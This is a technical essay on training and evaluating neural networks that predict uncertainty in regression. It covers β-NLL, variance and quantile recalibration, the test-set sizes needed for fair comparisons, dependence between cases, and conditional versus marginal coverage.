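A network learns in small steps, each changing the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Each case's contribution to a step depends on its gradient, the rate at which its loss changes with the prediction. For the squared error ½(y − μ)², the gradient with respect to the predicted mean μ is μ − y, so the cases with the largest errors have the most influence. For the Gaussian log loss, the gradient is (μ − y)/σ², where σ² is the predicted variance.

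Suppose a network that predicts temperature is still off by 3 °C on stormy days but only 0.3 °C on calm days, and its predicted standard deviations match those errors. The last row of the table shows a remedy, which is explained below.

| Training loss | Gradient on a stormy day | Gradient on a calm day |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 3 | 0.3 |
| Log loss | 3/9 = 0.33 | 0.3/0.09 = 3.33 |
| β-NLL with β = 0.5 | 3/3 = 1 | 0.3/0.3 = 1 |

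Under log loss, calm days have ten times as much influence on the mean as stormy days, although the network already predicts them well. This is sensible if stormy temperatures are noisy, because a noisy reading carries less information about the mean. But if stormy days follow a pattern the network hasn't learned, the high predicted variance slows learning, so the errors stay large and keep the variance high.

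In *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022) showed that training a network on log loss can leave its mean predictions poor. They trained a network on a sine curve of height 0.4 with a noise standard deviation of only 0.01. With squared error, the network fitted the curve in about 100,000 updates, but with log loss it still had not fitted the curve after 10 million. It first learned roughly the best straight line and a variance to match the leftover errors, then began to fit the curve from one end. As the predicted variance shrank at that end, the weight of each point in the badly fitted region fell to about a hundredth of its weight under equal weighting.

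In a second task, predicting how an object slides when pushed, the network trained on log loss predicted a high variance for a fraction of the cases and largely ignored them. According to Seitzer and colleagues, these were the most important cases to get right because they captured the physical interactions.

### β-NLL

The 2022 paper's remedy, β-NLL, multiplies each case's log loss by σ^(2β), with β between 0 and 1. The training program treats this weight as a constant when it computes gradients, so the gradient for the mean becomes (μ − y)/σ^(2−2β). Setting β to 0 gives ordinary log loss, and setting it to 1 gives the mean the same gradient as squared error. The gradient for the variance is still zero only when the predicted variance matches the squared errors.

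β-NLL is only for training. If β is 1 and one leaves out the constant ½ log(2π), its value for a case is lowest at a stated variance of 1/e, or 0.37, whatever the error. Seitzer and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring training with the ordinary log loss.

Tests of the remedy covered 12 standard data sets and a simulated robot arm that picks up objects. The middle columns of the table show the number of data sets on which each method was statistically indistinguishable from the best one.

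| Training loss | Best or tied on log loss | Best or tied on squared error | Robot arm, root mean squared error | Robot arm, NLPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 3 | 5 | 0.00163 | −18.7 |
| β-NLL, β = 0.5 | 5 | 7 | 0.00096 | −24.7 |
| Squared error | none | 12 | 0.00103 | none |
| Log loss, Student t | 10 | 5 | 0.00117 | −30.4 |

On the robot arm, training with β-NLL gave a log loss 6 nats lower than training on log loss itself, so the ordinary training had not found the minimum. A network that predicted a Student t distribution instead of a Gaussian had the best log loss, although its means were less accurate than those from β-NLL. An error in the predicted scale increases log loss less when the distribution has heavier tails.

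β-NLL is still in regular use. *CAAL* (2026) uses it as a baseline for predicting atmospheric quantities, and *Beyond Homoscedasticity* (2026) describes the gradient fault again, as "optimization laziness", for data in which some target values are rare. But Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, did not see the fault on 13 targets, ten of them properties of small molecules. They kept the version of each network with the most accurate mean on held-out data, and all the losses then gave similar point accuracy. They suspect that other researchers stopped training when the held-out log loss was lowest, which can happen before the mean has converged. This can't explain the sine curve, where even 10 million updates were not enough, but that curve had unusually little noise.

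*Halo* (2026) also argues that predicting a varying variance helps a network make better point forecasts. The molecular results are mixed. Training with ordinary log loss instead of squared error reduced the mean absolute error by 4–5% for one orbital energy and increased it by about as much for the internal energy.

### Training errors are too small

Changing the gradient for the mean does not prevent a second fault, which is that a large network can fit every training point exactly, including the noise. Its training errors then approach zero, and the training log loss falls without limit as the predicted variances shrink with them. The errors on new data do not shrink.

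Jordahn and colleagues measured the damage by computing test NLPD before and after multiplying all of a network's variances by one number, which they chose on held-out data.

| Target | Log loss, before | Log loss, after | β-NLL, before | β-NLL, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orbital energy of a molecule | 281 | −1.94 | 62.0 | −1.92 |
| Internal energy of a molecule | 28.5 | −2.93 | 30.1 | −2.86 |
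| Age from a photograph | 27.4 | 3.37 | 12.1 | 3.32 |
| California house prices | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Release year of a song | 3.43 | 3.38 | 3.37 | 3.35 |

A fall from 281 to −1.94 implies stated standard deviations roughly 24 times too small. Yet the variances were usually larger for harder molecules, so rescaling them by one number recovered most of what the network had learned. Jordahn and colleagues think the two bottom rows changed little because training on those data sets stopped before the networks could fit every point. *How to Train a Shallow Ensemble* (2026) also found multipliers close to 1 for models trained on log loss, so such training does not always cause this fault.

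The underlying problem is that the variance is fitted to errors on the same cases used to fit the mean. *Cross-Fitting for Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) tested whether changing the loss to β-NLL could solve this in networks that predict the unknown settings of a simulation. β-NLL improved the test log loss by about 0.9 nats, but the networks remained overconfident. Cross-fitting, which fits the variance to errors on cases left out when fitting the mean, improved the log loss by more than ten times as much.

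### One multiplier

Multiplying every stated standard deviation by s adds ln s to the width term and divides each squared z-score by s². If m is the mean squared z-score on the held-out cases, the part of NLPD that depends on s is

ln s + m/(2s²).

If every standard deviation in a set of Gaussian predictions is multiplied by s, the average NLPD is ln s + m/(2s²) plus a constant, where m is the mean squared standardised error before the change. The derivative with respect to s, 1/s − m/s³, is zero when s² = m. Using this value of s lowers both NLPD and MSLL by ½(m − 1 − ln m) on the cases used to calculate m. The predicted means do not change, so squared error stays the same.

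An analyst who wants the 95% intervals to contain 95% of the held-out outcomes would instead set s to the 95% quantile of the absolute z-scores divided by 1.96. For 50% intervals, s would be the median absolute z-score divided by 0.674.

If the z-scores are Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, all three rules give s = 2. Suppose instead that they follow a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has many small values and a few very large ones. Its variance is 3, so log loss is lowest at s = √3, or 1.73. Its 97.5% quantile is 3.18, so 95% coverage requires s = 1.62. Its 75% quantile is 0.765, so 50% coverage requires s = 1.13. The table gives long-run values when the stated standard deviation is 1 before the adjustment.

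| Forecast | Outcomes inside 50% interval | Outcomes inside 95% interval | NLPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, no adjustment | 45.2% | 85.5% | 2.419 |
| Gaussian, s = 1.13 | 50.0% | 88.7% | 2.211 |
| Gaussian, s = 1.62 | 64.7% | 95.0% | 1.973 |
| Gaussian, s = 1.73 | 67.3% | 95.7% | 1.968 |
| Student t, correct scale | 50.0% | 95.0% | 1.773 |

After the log-loss adjustment, QCE is below 0.01 at the 95% level but has risen from 0.05 to 0.17 at the 50% level. No value of s makes both intervals right, because s changes the Gaussian's width but not its shape. Even with the best value of s, the log loss is 0.195 nats higher than with the correct shape.

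Log loss differs by only 0.004 nats between the rows for 1.62 and 1.73, which is little reason to choose one over the other. This small difference also fits what Wibbeke and colleagues saw after recalibration, when proper scores often barely changed while coverage changed more.

Real networks can behave much like this example. Jordahn and colleagues report the coverage of their β-NLL networks after the log-loss adjustment, averaged over the 13 targets:

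| Nominal level | Coverage in the Student t example | Average coverage of the β-NLL networks |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 88.7% | 88.5% |
| 90% | 93.5% | 93.3% |
| 95% | 95.7% | 95.7% |
| 99% | 97.9% | 98.0% |

The intervals are too wide up to the 95% level and too narrow at 99%. The close match suggests heavy tails, but it doesn't prove that each network's z-scores follow this distribution, since an average over 13 targets can hide large differences.

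The log-loss multiplier is also sensitive to bad records. If 999 forecasts are correct and one outcome is 20 stated standard deviations from its predicted mean, the mean squared z-score rises from 1 to about 1.4. The multiplier then becomes 1.18 and raises coverage of the 95% intervals on clean data to 98%. The multiplier based on the 95% quantile would hardly change.

### Relabelling the quantiles

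Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, proposed adjusting the whole cumulative distribution. Their method works on PIT values, the probabilities that the model assigned to values at or below each outcome:

1. Compute the PIT value of every outcome in a calibration set.
2. For each probability p, find the share R(p) of these values that are at or below p.
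3. Replace every new cumulative distribution F(y) with R(F(y)).

If only 80 of 100 outcomes fell at or below their stated 95% quantiles, R(0.95) is 0.80, and the method relabels the stated 95% quantile as the 80% quantile. Kuleshov and colleagues recommend fitting R by isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting function that never decreases.

In the Student t example, this adjustment would correct the 50% and 95% intervals together. It can also remove a bias if the bias is the same number of stated standard deviations in every case. But it applies the same R to every forecast, so it can't correct errors that cancel across cases. The forecaster who stated 0.79 and 0.40 degrees on two kinds of day already has uniform PIT values, so R(p) = p and the adjustment leaves the forecasts unchanged.

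Kuleshov and colleagues tested the method on eight data sets with between 194 and 8,192 cases. For a neural network, their calibration score improved on all eight, for example from 0.183 to 0.024 on stock prices. For Bayesian linear regression, it improved on six and got slightly worse on two. They advise fitting R to a separate set of data, but in these tests they fitted it to the same data as the model and reported no significant overfitting.

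They also simulated a shop ordering perishable goods. Orders based on the recalibrated forecasts earned \$61,690, compared with \$60,894 for a deep ensemble and \$60,082 for a version of dropout. The table omits the same network without recalibration, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from recalibrating.

Kuleshov and colleagues note that forecasts may become less sharp if the original model was overconfident. This is desirable, since the original intervals were too narrow. The effect on the density is more of a problem.

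### What happens to the density

When a recalibration map R is applied to a model's cumulative distribution function F, the chain rule gives the recalibrated density at y as the original density multiplied by the slope of R at F(y). Estimating R by counting the calibration set's PIT values gives a step function, which is flat between those values. The slope there is zero, so the new density is also zero, and almost any new outcome has an infinite log loss. The distribution still has usable quantiles, and its coverage may be excellent.

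Joining the points with straight lines makes the loss finite but does not remove the problem. With n calibration cases, R rises by 1/(n + 1) between neighbouring PIT values, so its slope is 1/((n + 1) × gap). The gaps vary by chance, and a new outcome is more likely to land in a wide gap, where the slope is low. If the original model was perfectly calibrated, this raises the average loss by an amount that approaches 1 − γ, or 0.42 nats per case, as n grows, where γ is Euler's constant (0.577).

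Collecting more calibration data does not reduce this penalty. It makes the values of R more accurate, so coverage improves, but the slopes stay just as uneven. Understating every standard deviation by about 40% would produce a penalty of about the same size.

Dheur and Ben Taieb proposed a smoother R, with a gradual S-shaped curve in place of each step. The slope for a new outcome is then averaged over many neighbouring PIT values.

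### Recalibration and penalties on 57 data sets

In a 2023 study, Dheur and Ben Taieb compared eight calibration methods on 57 data sets from three public collections. Each data set had between 135 and 50,000 training cases. In each of five random splits, they used 65% of the data for training, 10% for validation, 15% for calibration and 10% for testing. They started from three networks: a mixture of three Gaussians trained on log loss, the same mixture trained on CRPS, and a network that predicts 64 quantiles.

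The paper is inconsistent about how often the log-loss network was miscalibrated before any adjustment. It reports that tests rejected perfect calibration on 11 of the 57 data sets, but also that most of the data sets had a p-value of zero, which would imply many more rejections.

Half of the methods adjust a trained model, using the staircase, straight-line or smooth version of R or, for the quantile network, a conformal correction. The other half add a penalty for non-uniform PIT values to the training loss. Some of these replace the count of outcomes with a smooth approximation so that the penalty has a useful gradient. A forecast that ignores the inputs could still have a low penalty, so these methods combine the penalty with a proper score. For each data set, Dheur and Ben Taieb chose the penalty strength that gave the best calibration on validation data without raising CRPS by more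 than 10%.

Dheur and Ben Taieb measured calibration by the average gap between each probability and the share of PIT values at or below it. The adjustments made after training were significantly better on this measure than the penalties, whichever network they were applied to. The penalties usually gave better CRPS, but they point out that the 10% limit partly guaranteed this.

Log loss became infinite when R was a staircase, rose substantially when R was made of straight lines, and rose much less when R was smooth. For the network trained on log loss, the penalties improved calibration with little change in log loss, CRPS or sharpness. For the quantile network, the conformal correction widened the forecasts and the penalty narrowed them, but the correction gave better calibration and CRPS than the penalty did.

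Using a penalty and an adjustment together did not significantly improve calibration and tended to worsen log loss, CRPS and sharpness. Fitting the adjustment to the training data, as Kuleshov and colleagues had done, left more data for the model but gave significantly worse calibration than fitting it to a separate set. Because the targets have different units, the study reports standardised effects rather than nats, so its results show the direction of each change better than its practical size.

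### Changing the shape or the variances

Kelen and colleagues train networks to output samples by minimising CRPS, which avoids assuming a Gaussian shape. The second term of the CRPS rewards distance between samples, and this reward is too small if the average includes each sample's zero distance from itself. With one sample, the reward disappears and the best output is the median. With ten, the Gaussian that minimises this score has a standard deviation 17% too small, and its 95% intervals contain 89% of outcomes. Kelen and colleagues correct the formula, but they call the uncorrected result underconfident when it is overconfident.

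After training a Gaussian process, Pion and Vazquez keep its mean but replace the Gaussian around it with a generalised normal distribution, which has one parameter for scale and another for tail heaviness. They fit both parameters to z-scores from cross-validation. In an example with 150 training points and 1,500 test points, this made the PIT values more uniform. The root mean squared error stayed the same because the mean had not changed. Unlike a staircase, the new distribution has a smooth density, so its log loss stays meaningful.

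A more flexible adjustment does not always work better. Jordahn and colleagues also tried isotonic regression, which they used differently from Kuleshov, to map each predicted variance to its typical squared error. On most molecular targets, this gave about the same log loss as a single multiplier. On ages from photographs, the β-NLL network's loss was 6.57 with isotonic regression and 3.32 with the multiplier, even though about 2,400 held-out cases were available.

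Their own method first trains the network to predict the mean, using squared error. It then freezes the network and fits simple linear formulas for the variance to held-out data. The formulas use the network's intermediate layers because the last layer may have discarded information that affects only the noise. In one version, a single formula uses all the layers. In the other, each layer has its own formula, and the forecast is an equally weighted mixture of the resulting Gaussians.

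| Method | Outcomes inside 80% interval | Outcomes inside 95% interval | Relative width of 95% interval | Average rank on interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-NLL, one multiplier | 88.5% | 95.7% | 1.12 | 3.2 |
| Mixture over layers | 88.6% | 96.8% | 1.33 | 3.6 |
| Single formula | 81.7% | 93.2% | 0.87 | 2.0 |
| Conformal, constant width | 80.2% | 94.9% | 1.00 | 5.1 |
| Conformal, varying width | 79.5% | 94.7% | 1.11 | 3.7 |

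The figures are averages over the 13 targets, and the ranks are out of nine methods. The conformal methods have the best coverage, but the single formula has the best interval score. Its intervals are narrower, though they miss slightly too often at the 95% level. The mixture has the widest intervals in the table, but on 10 of the 13 targets it has a better log loss than every network that learned its mean and variance together.

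The mixture does well on log loss because it protects against a single variance that is far too small. With five layers, its loss on any case can exceed that of its best component by at most ln 5, or 1.6 nats. The single formula has no such limit. On UMA, a large pretrained model of molecular energies, the single formula had the lowest calibration error, 0.105, against 0.133 for the mixture and 0.209 for one constant variance. But it also had the highest average NLPD, 2.07 with a standard error of 1.93, compared with 0.29 for the constant variance and −1.36 for the mixture.

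## How much test data does a fair comparison need?

On UMA, the single formula's NLPD of 2.07 had a standard error (the typical distance between an average and its long-run value) of 1.93. Even its 3.4-nat gap from the mixture is therefore less than two standard errors, a threshold analysts often use because chance alone produces a difference that large about 5% of the time.

### The standard error of each measure

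If a share q of outcomes falls inside the intervals in the long run, coverage on n independent test cases has a standard error of √(q(1−q)/n). The standard error of NLPD is the standard deviation of the individual losses divided by √n. When Gaussian forecasts are correct and σ is the same for every case, the losses differ only in the surprise term, whose standard deviation is √½, or 0.71 nats.

For MSLL, the relevant standard deviation is that of the case-by-case difference between the model's loss and the trivial model's loss. If the forecasts are correct and the targets are Gaussian, it equals √(1 − SMSE), which is 0.97 nats for the temperature model. MSLL is noisier than NLPD here because the trivial model's loss also varies by chance.

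| Test cases | Standard error of 95% coverage | Standard error of NLPD | Standard error of MSLL | Average QCE of a perfectly calibrated model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 0.031 | 0.099 | 0.136 | 0.025 |
| 100 | 0.022 | 0.071 | 0.097 | 0.017 |
| 1,000 | 0.007 | 0.022 | 0.031 | 0.0055 |

The last column is above zero because QCE is an absolute value, so chance errors in either direction raise it. A perfectly calibrated model would therefore typically get a QCE of 0.02 on 100 cases. Measuring coverage to within 0.01, at two standard errors, takes about 1,900 cases.

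Binning increases the bias. If an analyst divides 1,000 cases into 10 equal bins, each bin has as much chance error as a 100-case test, so C-QCE averages 0.017 for a perfectly calibrated model, three times the pooled figure. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) derives a similar upward bias for classifiers, which grows with the number of bins and shrinks with the number of cases. Wibbeke and colleagues suggest a minimum of 500–1,000 cases, which leaves only 50–100 in each of 10 bins.

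### What 51 points can show about coverage

The GPyTorch tutorial prints a QCE of 0.01, which means that 48 or 49 of the 51 outcomes fell inside the interval. This is the lowest score possible, because coverage moves in steps of 1/51, or about 0.02. A perfectly calibrated model would get this score 48% of the time, and a model whose intervals contain only 90% of outcomes in the long run would get it 21% of the time.

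A confidence interval for coverage shows this uncertainty. The usual formula, the observed share plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, gives 87.7% to 100.6% for 48 of 51, which includes impossible values. If all 51 outcomes were covered, the interval's width would be zero. Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, prefer the Clopper–Pearson interval when coverage is close to 1. It includes every long-run coverage that gives at least a 2.5% chance of a count this low or lower and at least a 2.5% chance of a count this high or higher. The interval is 83.8% to 98.8% for 48 of 51, and 86.5% to 99.5% for 49. Reporting it with the observed coverage is more informative than reporting QCE alone, because it also shows the direction of the error.

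Conformal prediction adds another source of variation, because the width of the intervals depends on which cases the analyst held out for calibration. With 99 held-out cases, the long-run coverage of nominal 95% intervals has a standard deviation of 0.022. Measuring coverage on 100 test cases brings the total standard deviation to 0.031. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) suggests 1,000 held-out cases for most purposes, which would reduce the 0.022 to 0.007.

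### Comparing models case by case

Suppose two temperature models predict the same means, but one predicts the correct standard deviation of 2 °C and the other predicts 1.8 °C. Over 1,000 days, their expected NLPDs, plus or minus two standard errors, are 2.112 ± 0.045 and 2.124 ± 0.055. The ranges overlap almost completely, yet 1,000 days are enough to separate the models, because an unusual day raises both losses together and the difference between them therefore varies much less than either loss.

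The paired method subtracts one model's loss from the other's on each day. If these differences have standard deviation s over n days, their average has a standard error of s/√n. Here s is only 0.166 nats, so the expected difference is 0.012 ± 0.010. *Social Signal Bench* (2026), a benchmark for video and audio, makes the same point about overlapping intervals and reports an interval for the difference. If the two temperature models were tested on separate sets of days, each would need about 35,500 days for the expected difference to reach two standard errors.

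The same standard error applies to differences in MSLL.

Two papers on testing language models give different figures for how many cases this method needs before the normal approximation is safe. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends paired comparison because it increases statistical power without requiring more data, and accepts the approximation above about 100 cases. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) puts the limit at a few hundred. The higher figure is safer for Gaussian log loss because squared z-scores are strongly skewed.

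### Finding a 10% error in the standard deviation

The model with a predictive standard deviation of 1.8 °C has a long-run coverage of 92.2% at the 95% level, a gap of 0.0277. For a calibrated model, the standard error of coverage is 0.218/√n, so the gap equals two standard errors when n is about 250. The paired log-loss difference is 0.0119 nats with a standard error of 0.166/√n, so it equals two standard errors when n is about 770.

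At these sizes, only about half of test sets would show a gap of two standard errors or more. An 80% chance of seeing such a gap requires about 570 test cases for coverage and 1,560 for log loss.

Checking coverage reveals the fault with less test data because the correct value is known. The overconfident model's 95% intervals should contain 95% of observations, but they contain only 92.2%. The paired comparison tests whether the correct model forecasts better, and the difference is very small. The overconfident model has the lower loss on the 66% of days when the temperature is close to the forecast mean, but the correct model has the lower average loss because its advantage on the other days is larger.

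The analyst can detect the fault with even fewer cases by comparing log loss with a known target too. If 1.8 °C were correct, the model's NLPD would average 2.007. Its actual average is 2.124, and the difference reaches two standard errors at about 145 cases. For given standard deviations, this is the same as testing whether the mean squared z-score is 1. Pernot (2024), in *Negative impact of heavy-tailed uncertainty and error distributions*, recommends that test for average calibration, with reservations about heavy tails.

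The advantage of coverage over the paired comparison also depends on the fault. The table gives the number of cases at which the expected gap equals two standard errors. Figures below 20 are rough because the normal approximation is poor with so few cases.

| Fault | Through 95% coverage | Through paired log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation 10% too small | 250 | 770 |
| Standard deviation twice the correct one | 76 | 11 |
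| Climatological forecast instead of the ideal one | never | 17 |

The last row uses the simulated weather, where log loss would expose the climatological forecaster in less than three weeks of daily forecasts.

### When the cases are not independent

All these figures assume independent test cases, but consecutive days often share their weather and therefore their forecast errors. The Diebold–Mariano test, published in 1995, allows for this by dividing the average loss difference by a standard error that includes the dependence:

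DM = √n × d̄ / √(γ₀ + 2γ₁ + 2γ₂ + …),

where d̄ is the average difference, γ₀ is the variance of the differences and γⱼ is the covariance between differences j steps apart. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) applies the test to whole predictive distributions under any proper score.

If the correlation between the differences is 0.5 for neighbouring days and halves with each additional day between them, the sum under the root is three times γ₀. Detecting the 10% error with log loss would then take about 2,300 days of test data. An analyst who ignored the dependence would see a gap of at least two standard errors between equally good models about a quarter of the time.

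The covariances are hard to estimate from a short series. In *ForeComp*, Shin and Schor (2026) simulated 75 forecasts made 12 steps ahead by equally good methods. The original test, with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, found a difference 16% of the time. The fixed-b version, which includes more covariances and raises the threshold to allow for the error in estimating them, found one 5.2% of the time.

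They also compared professional forecasts of US output growth with a no-change forecast over 40 quarters, using squared error. The original statistic was 2.79, above its threshold of 1.96. The fixed-b statistic was 2.26, below its threshold of about 2.64 for a series this short. Shin and Schor advise trusting the fixed-b result when the two disagree. Even the fixed-b result may fail if the dependence fades very slowly, according to *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* (2024).

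Dependence also arises within groups. *Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices*, a 2020 review, notes that forecasters predict all 24 hourly prices for a day at once, from the same information. Adding up each day's losses before testing avoids counting one day as 24 independent cases. Similarly, if a medical test set has 10 recordings from each of 100 patients, and loss differences within a patient have a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 recordings count as only about 180 independent ones. *Social Signal Bench* resamples whole recordings, keeping each recording's clips together, and gives no interval for a signal found in fewer than 20 recordings.

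### Repeating the split

A comparison on one test set concerns two trained models. To compare the methods that produced them, researchers often split the data at random many times, retrain both methods and average the results. The splits reuse the same data, so their results are not independent. Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, give the variance of an average over K splits as

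σ²/K + τ(K − 1)/K,

where σ² is the variance of one split's result and τ is the covariance between two. More splits shrink only the first term. A common approximation by Nadeau and Bengio sets τ to σ² times the share of data held out for testing.

*Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives an example with 50 splits, each training on nine tenths of the data and testing on the rest. The average difference between two methods is 0.025, with a standard deviation of 0.040 across splits. Treating the splits as independent gives a t statistic of 4.42 and a p-value of 0.00006. Nadeau and Bengio's correction gives 1.73 and 0.091. With the same average and standard deviation, even infinitely many splits would raise the corrected statistic only to 1.88, below 1.96.

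Repeated splitting can still improve an estimate more than the approximation suggests. With a fifth of the data held out, the approximation implies little benefit beyond five splits, but on real data Eve and colleagues found that 20 splits could be as informative as a single test set 11 times as large. For confidence intervals with the correction, *Constructing Confidence Intervals for 'the' Generalization Error* (2024) settles on about 25 repetitions. In one of its experiments, which used a decision tree and 10,000 cases, further repetitions made the intervals less reliable.

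### When a few cases decide the mean

A standard error is itself an estimate, and large losses can make it unreliable. The single error of 20 stated standard deviations described earlier adds 0.2 nats to the NLPD of 1,000 cases, but it also raises the standard error to about 0.2. One bad record is therefore more likely to hide a real difference than to create a significant one. A test set can also miss rare failures entirely. If a model fails badly on 1 case in 1,000, a test set of 500 has a 61% chance of containing no such case, and the other losses would not show the risk.

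Bootstrapping recomputes the average on many random resamples of the test cases, so it cannot make up for cases that the test set lacks. Pernot simulated sets of 5,000 calibrated forecasts with z-scores from Student t distributions. The 95% bootstrap intervals for the mean squared z-score became unreliable below about six degrees of freedom. At 2.1 degrees of freedom, only 65% of the intervals contained the correct value of 1.

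Real data can be this difficult. Pernot screens for the problem with a skewness statistic, a scaled difference between the mean and median of the squared z-scores. The statistic is 0.64 for Gaussian errors, and Pernot distrusts the results when it exceeds 0.8. Two of nine data sets from chemistry and materials science exceeded that limit, as did nearly half of a later collection of 33. One of the 33 had a very large mean squared z-score but still passed the calibration test because its interval was so wide.

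The paired log-loss difference has similar problems. Sivula, Magnusson and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty in Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation Based Model Comparison*, studied comparisons in which each case in turn serves as the test case. The estimated uncertainty was unreliable when there were fewer than about 100 cases, when the data had outliers that the models did not allow for, or when the models made similar predictions. More data does not always fix the last problem, but choosing the wrong one of two similar models reduces accuracy only slightly.

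### Choosing the measure afterwards

Standard errors don't correct for choosing a measure after seeing the results. If two models were equally good on 13 independent measures, at least one measure would show a significant difference at the 5% level 49% of the time. Real measures overlap, so the actual figure is lower but still above 5%. Choosing the coverage level after seeing the results has the same effect. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) suggests considering several scores, since the winner can depend on the score.

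Choosing the best-scoring of many models also exaggerates how good it is. Among 20 equally good models with independent chance errors, the best score will on average be 1.9 standard errors too good. Sivula and colleagues advise against using cross-validation scores directly to select from a large number of models. It is fairer to choose the main measure and coverage level in advance, select the model on validation data, and use the test set once, for the selected model and the main model it is compared with.

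## Can a model do well on all three measures and still mislead?

A model can have a QCE of zero and a log loss close to the lowest possible on a test set of any size, and still give some users intervals that miss the true value too often. NLPD, MSLL and QCE all average over the test cases, but each user depends on the forecasts for particular cases.

### Right on average, wrong in both towns

Suppose a model forecasts noon temperatures for an inland town and a coastal town, with half of the forecasts for each. Its means are correct, and its standard deviation is always 2 °C. The correct standard deviation is 2.24 °C inland and 1.69 °C on the coast.

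| | Inland | Coast | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes inside 95% interval | 92% | 98% | 95% |
| QCE at 95% | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Log loss above the correct forecast's (nats) | 0.014 | 0.026 | 0.020 |

The model's NLPD is 2.10, against 2.08 for the correct forecast. If temperatures vary over the year with a standard deviation of 8 °C, its MSLL is −1.40, against −1.42. These averages would not worry an analyst. The model's intervals cover 95% of all cases together (marginal coverage), but not 95% of the cases within each town (conditional coverage).

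The error is more obvious inland, where temperatures fall outside the interval on 8% of days and a hospital sees readings above the upper limit on 4% of days instead of 2.5%. Users on the coast get intervals 19% wider than necessary, which costs them money if they keep staff or equipment on standby for the whole range. Log loss penalises the coastal error more, so even a breakdown by town would not show which error does more harm.

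The imbalance can be much worse. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) describe a doctor whose 95% intervals miss the outcome for every patient under 25 but cover older patients often enough to compensate. If 5% of the patients are under 25 and everyone else's intervals always contain the outcome, QCE is zero. Log loss would be a better warning here, because the lower limit that coverage places on miscalibration, applied to each age group, implies an excess loss of at least 0.20 nats per patient.

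A reasonable-looking rule can produce intervals with the right coverage overall but the wrong coverage at particular inputs. Lei and Wasserman (2014), in *Distribution-free prediction bands for non-parametric regression*, give an example in which the input and target are independent standard Gaussians. The smallest region containing 90% of the pairs is a disc of radius 2.15, and slicing it at the observed input gives an interval for the target. This interval contains 97% of outcomes when the input is 0 but 56% when it is 2. In 3% of cases, the input lies outside the disc and the interval is empty. The correct 90% interval is ±1.64 for every input, because the input carries no information about the target.

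### Checking coverage within groups

An analyst can compute coverage separately for each town, but must first suspect that the towns differ. With about 100 test cases per town, the expected difference between 92% and 98% coverage is about two standard errors.

Conditional quantile calibration error (C-QCE) avoids this by grouping cases by their predicted standard deviation. It can't detect the fault in the example, because the model predicts a standard deviation of 2 °C everywhere, which puts all the cases in one bin. If the correct standard deviation were instead 2 °C in both towns, and the model predicted 1.79 °C inland and 2.37 °C on the coast, coverage and excess log loss would be the same as before, but C-QCE would be 0.03.

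The number of bins matters too. Here are the average values of C-QCE on 1,000 test cases in this second version, with equal bins that each contain one town:

| Bins | Faulty model | Perfectly calibrated model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.030 | 0.008 |
| 20 | 0.035 | 0.025 |

With 20 bins, chance errors nearly hide the fault. *Parametric and Multivariate Uncertainty Calibration for Regression and Object Detection* used 20, and netcal uses 10 by default. netcal can drop bins with too few cases, but its default minimum is one. *Colorful Pinball* (2025) aims for hundreds of cases per group, so that coverage is accurate to about a percentage point.

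Measures that all group predictions by stated uncertainty can still disagree. In one test of an object detector in the 2022 paper, isotonic regression lowered the average C-QCE from 0.040 to 0.017 but raised the uncertainty calibration error, which compares squared errors with variances, from 19.7 to 39.2. Rescaling the variance instead raised the average C-QCE to 0.061 and lowered the uncertainty calibration error to 3.4. The detector's errors had heavy tails, so no single Gaussian scale could match both the quantiles and the variance.

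Another approach is to search for the worst group. Worst-slab coverage is the lowest coverage in any slice of the input space that contains enough cases, where a slice is the region in which some weighted sum of the inputs lies between two limits. Chance alone makes some slices look bad. If a perfectly calibrated model is tested on 1,000 cases in ten separate slices of 100, the lowest of the ten coverages averages about 91%. *Colorful Pinball* reduces this bias by finding the worst slice on one half of the data and measuring its coverage on the other.

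In *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) train a classifier to predict, from the inputs, whether each outcome will fall inside its interval. If coverage is 95% at every input, always predicting 95% gives the lowest possible expected loss under a proper score. The excess risk of the target coverage (ERT) is how much the best possible classifier reduces expected loss compared with that constant prediction.

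In the two-town example, a classifier given the town would predict coverage of 92% and 98%. Its log loss is 0.010 nats lower than that of the constant prediction. This is about half of the model's full excess of 0.020 nats, because the classifier uses only whether outcomes fall inside the intervals. Another version of ERT measures the average absolute gap in coverage, which is 0.03 here.

Braun and colleagues use cross-validation so that no classifier is scored on cases it has learned from. Modern classifiers needed much less data to detect uneven coverage than the usual method, which groups inputs into clusters. But a classifier's long-run score is only a lower bound on the true ERT, so a score near zero may mean that the classifier is weak or lacks a relevant input. *Conformal Prediction Assessment* (2026) also estimates coverage as a function of the inputs, and warns that for an arbitrary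 method this may be as hard as learning the target's whole conditional distribution.

### Why nobody can guarantee coverage at every input

A method can't guarantee 95% coverage at every input for all data distributions and still be useful. Lei and Wasserman proved in 2014 that, with continuous inputs, such a method's intervals would need infinite average length.

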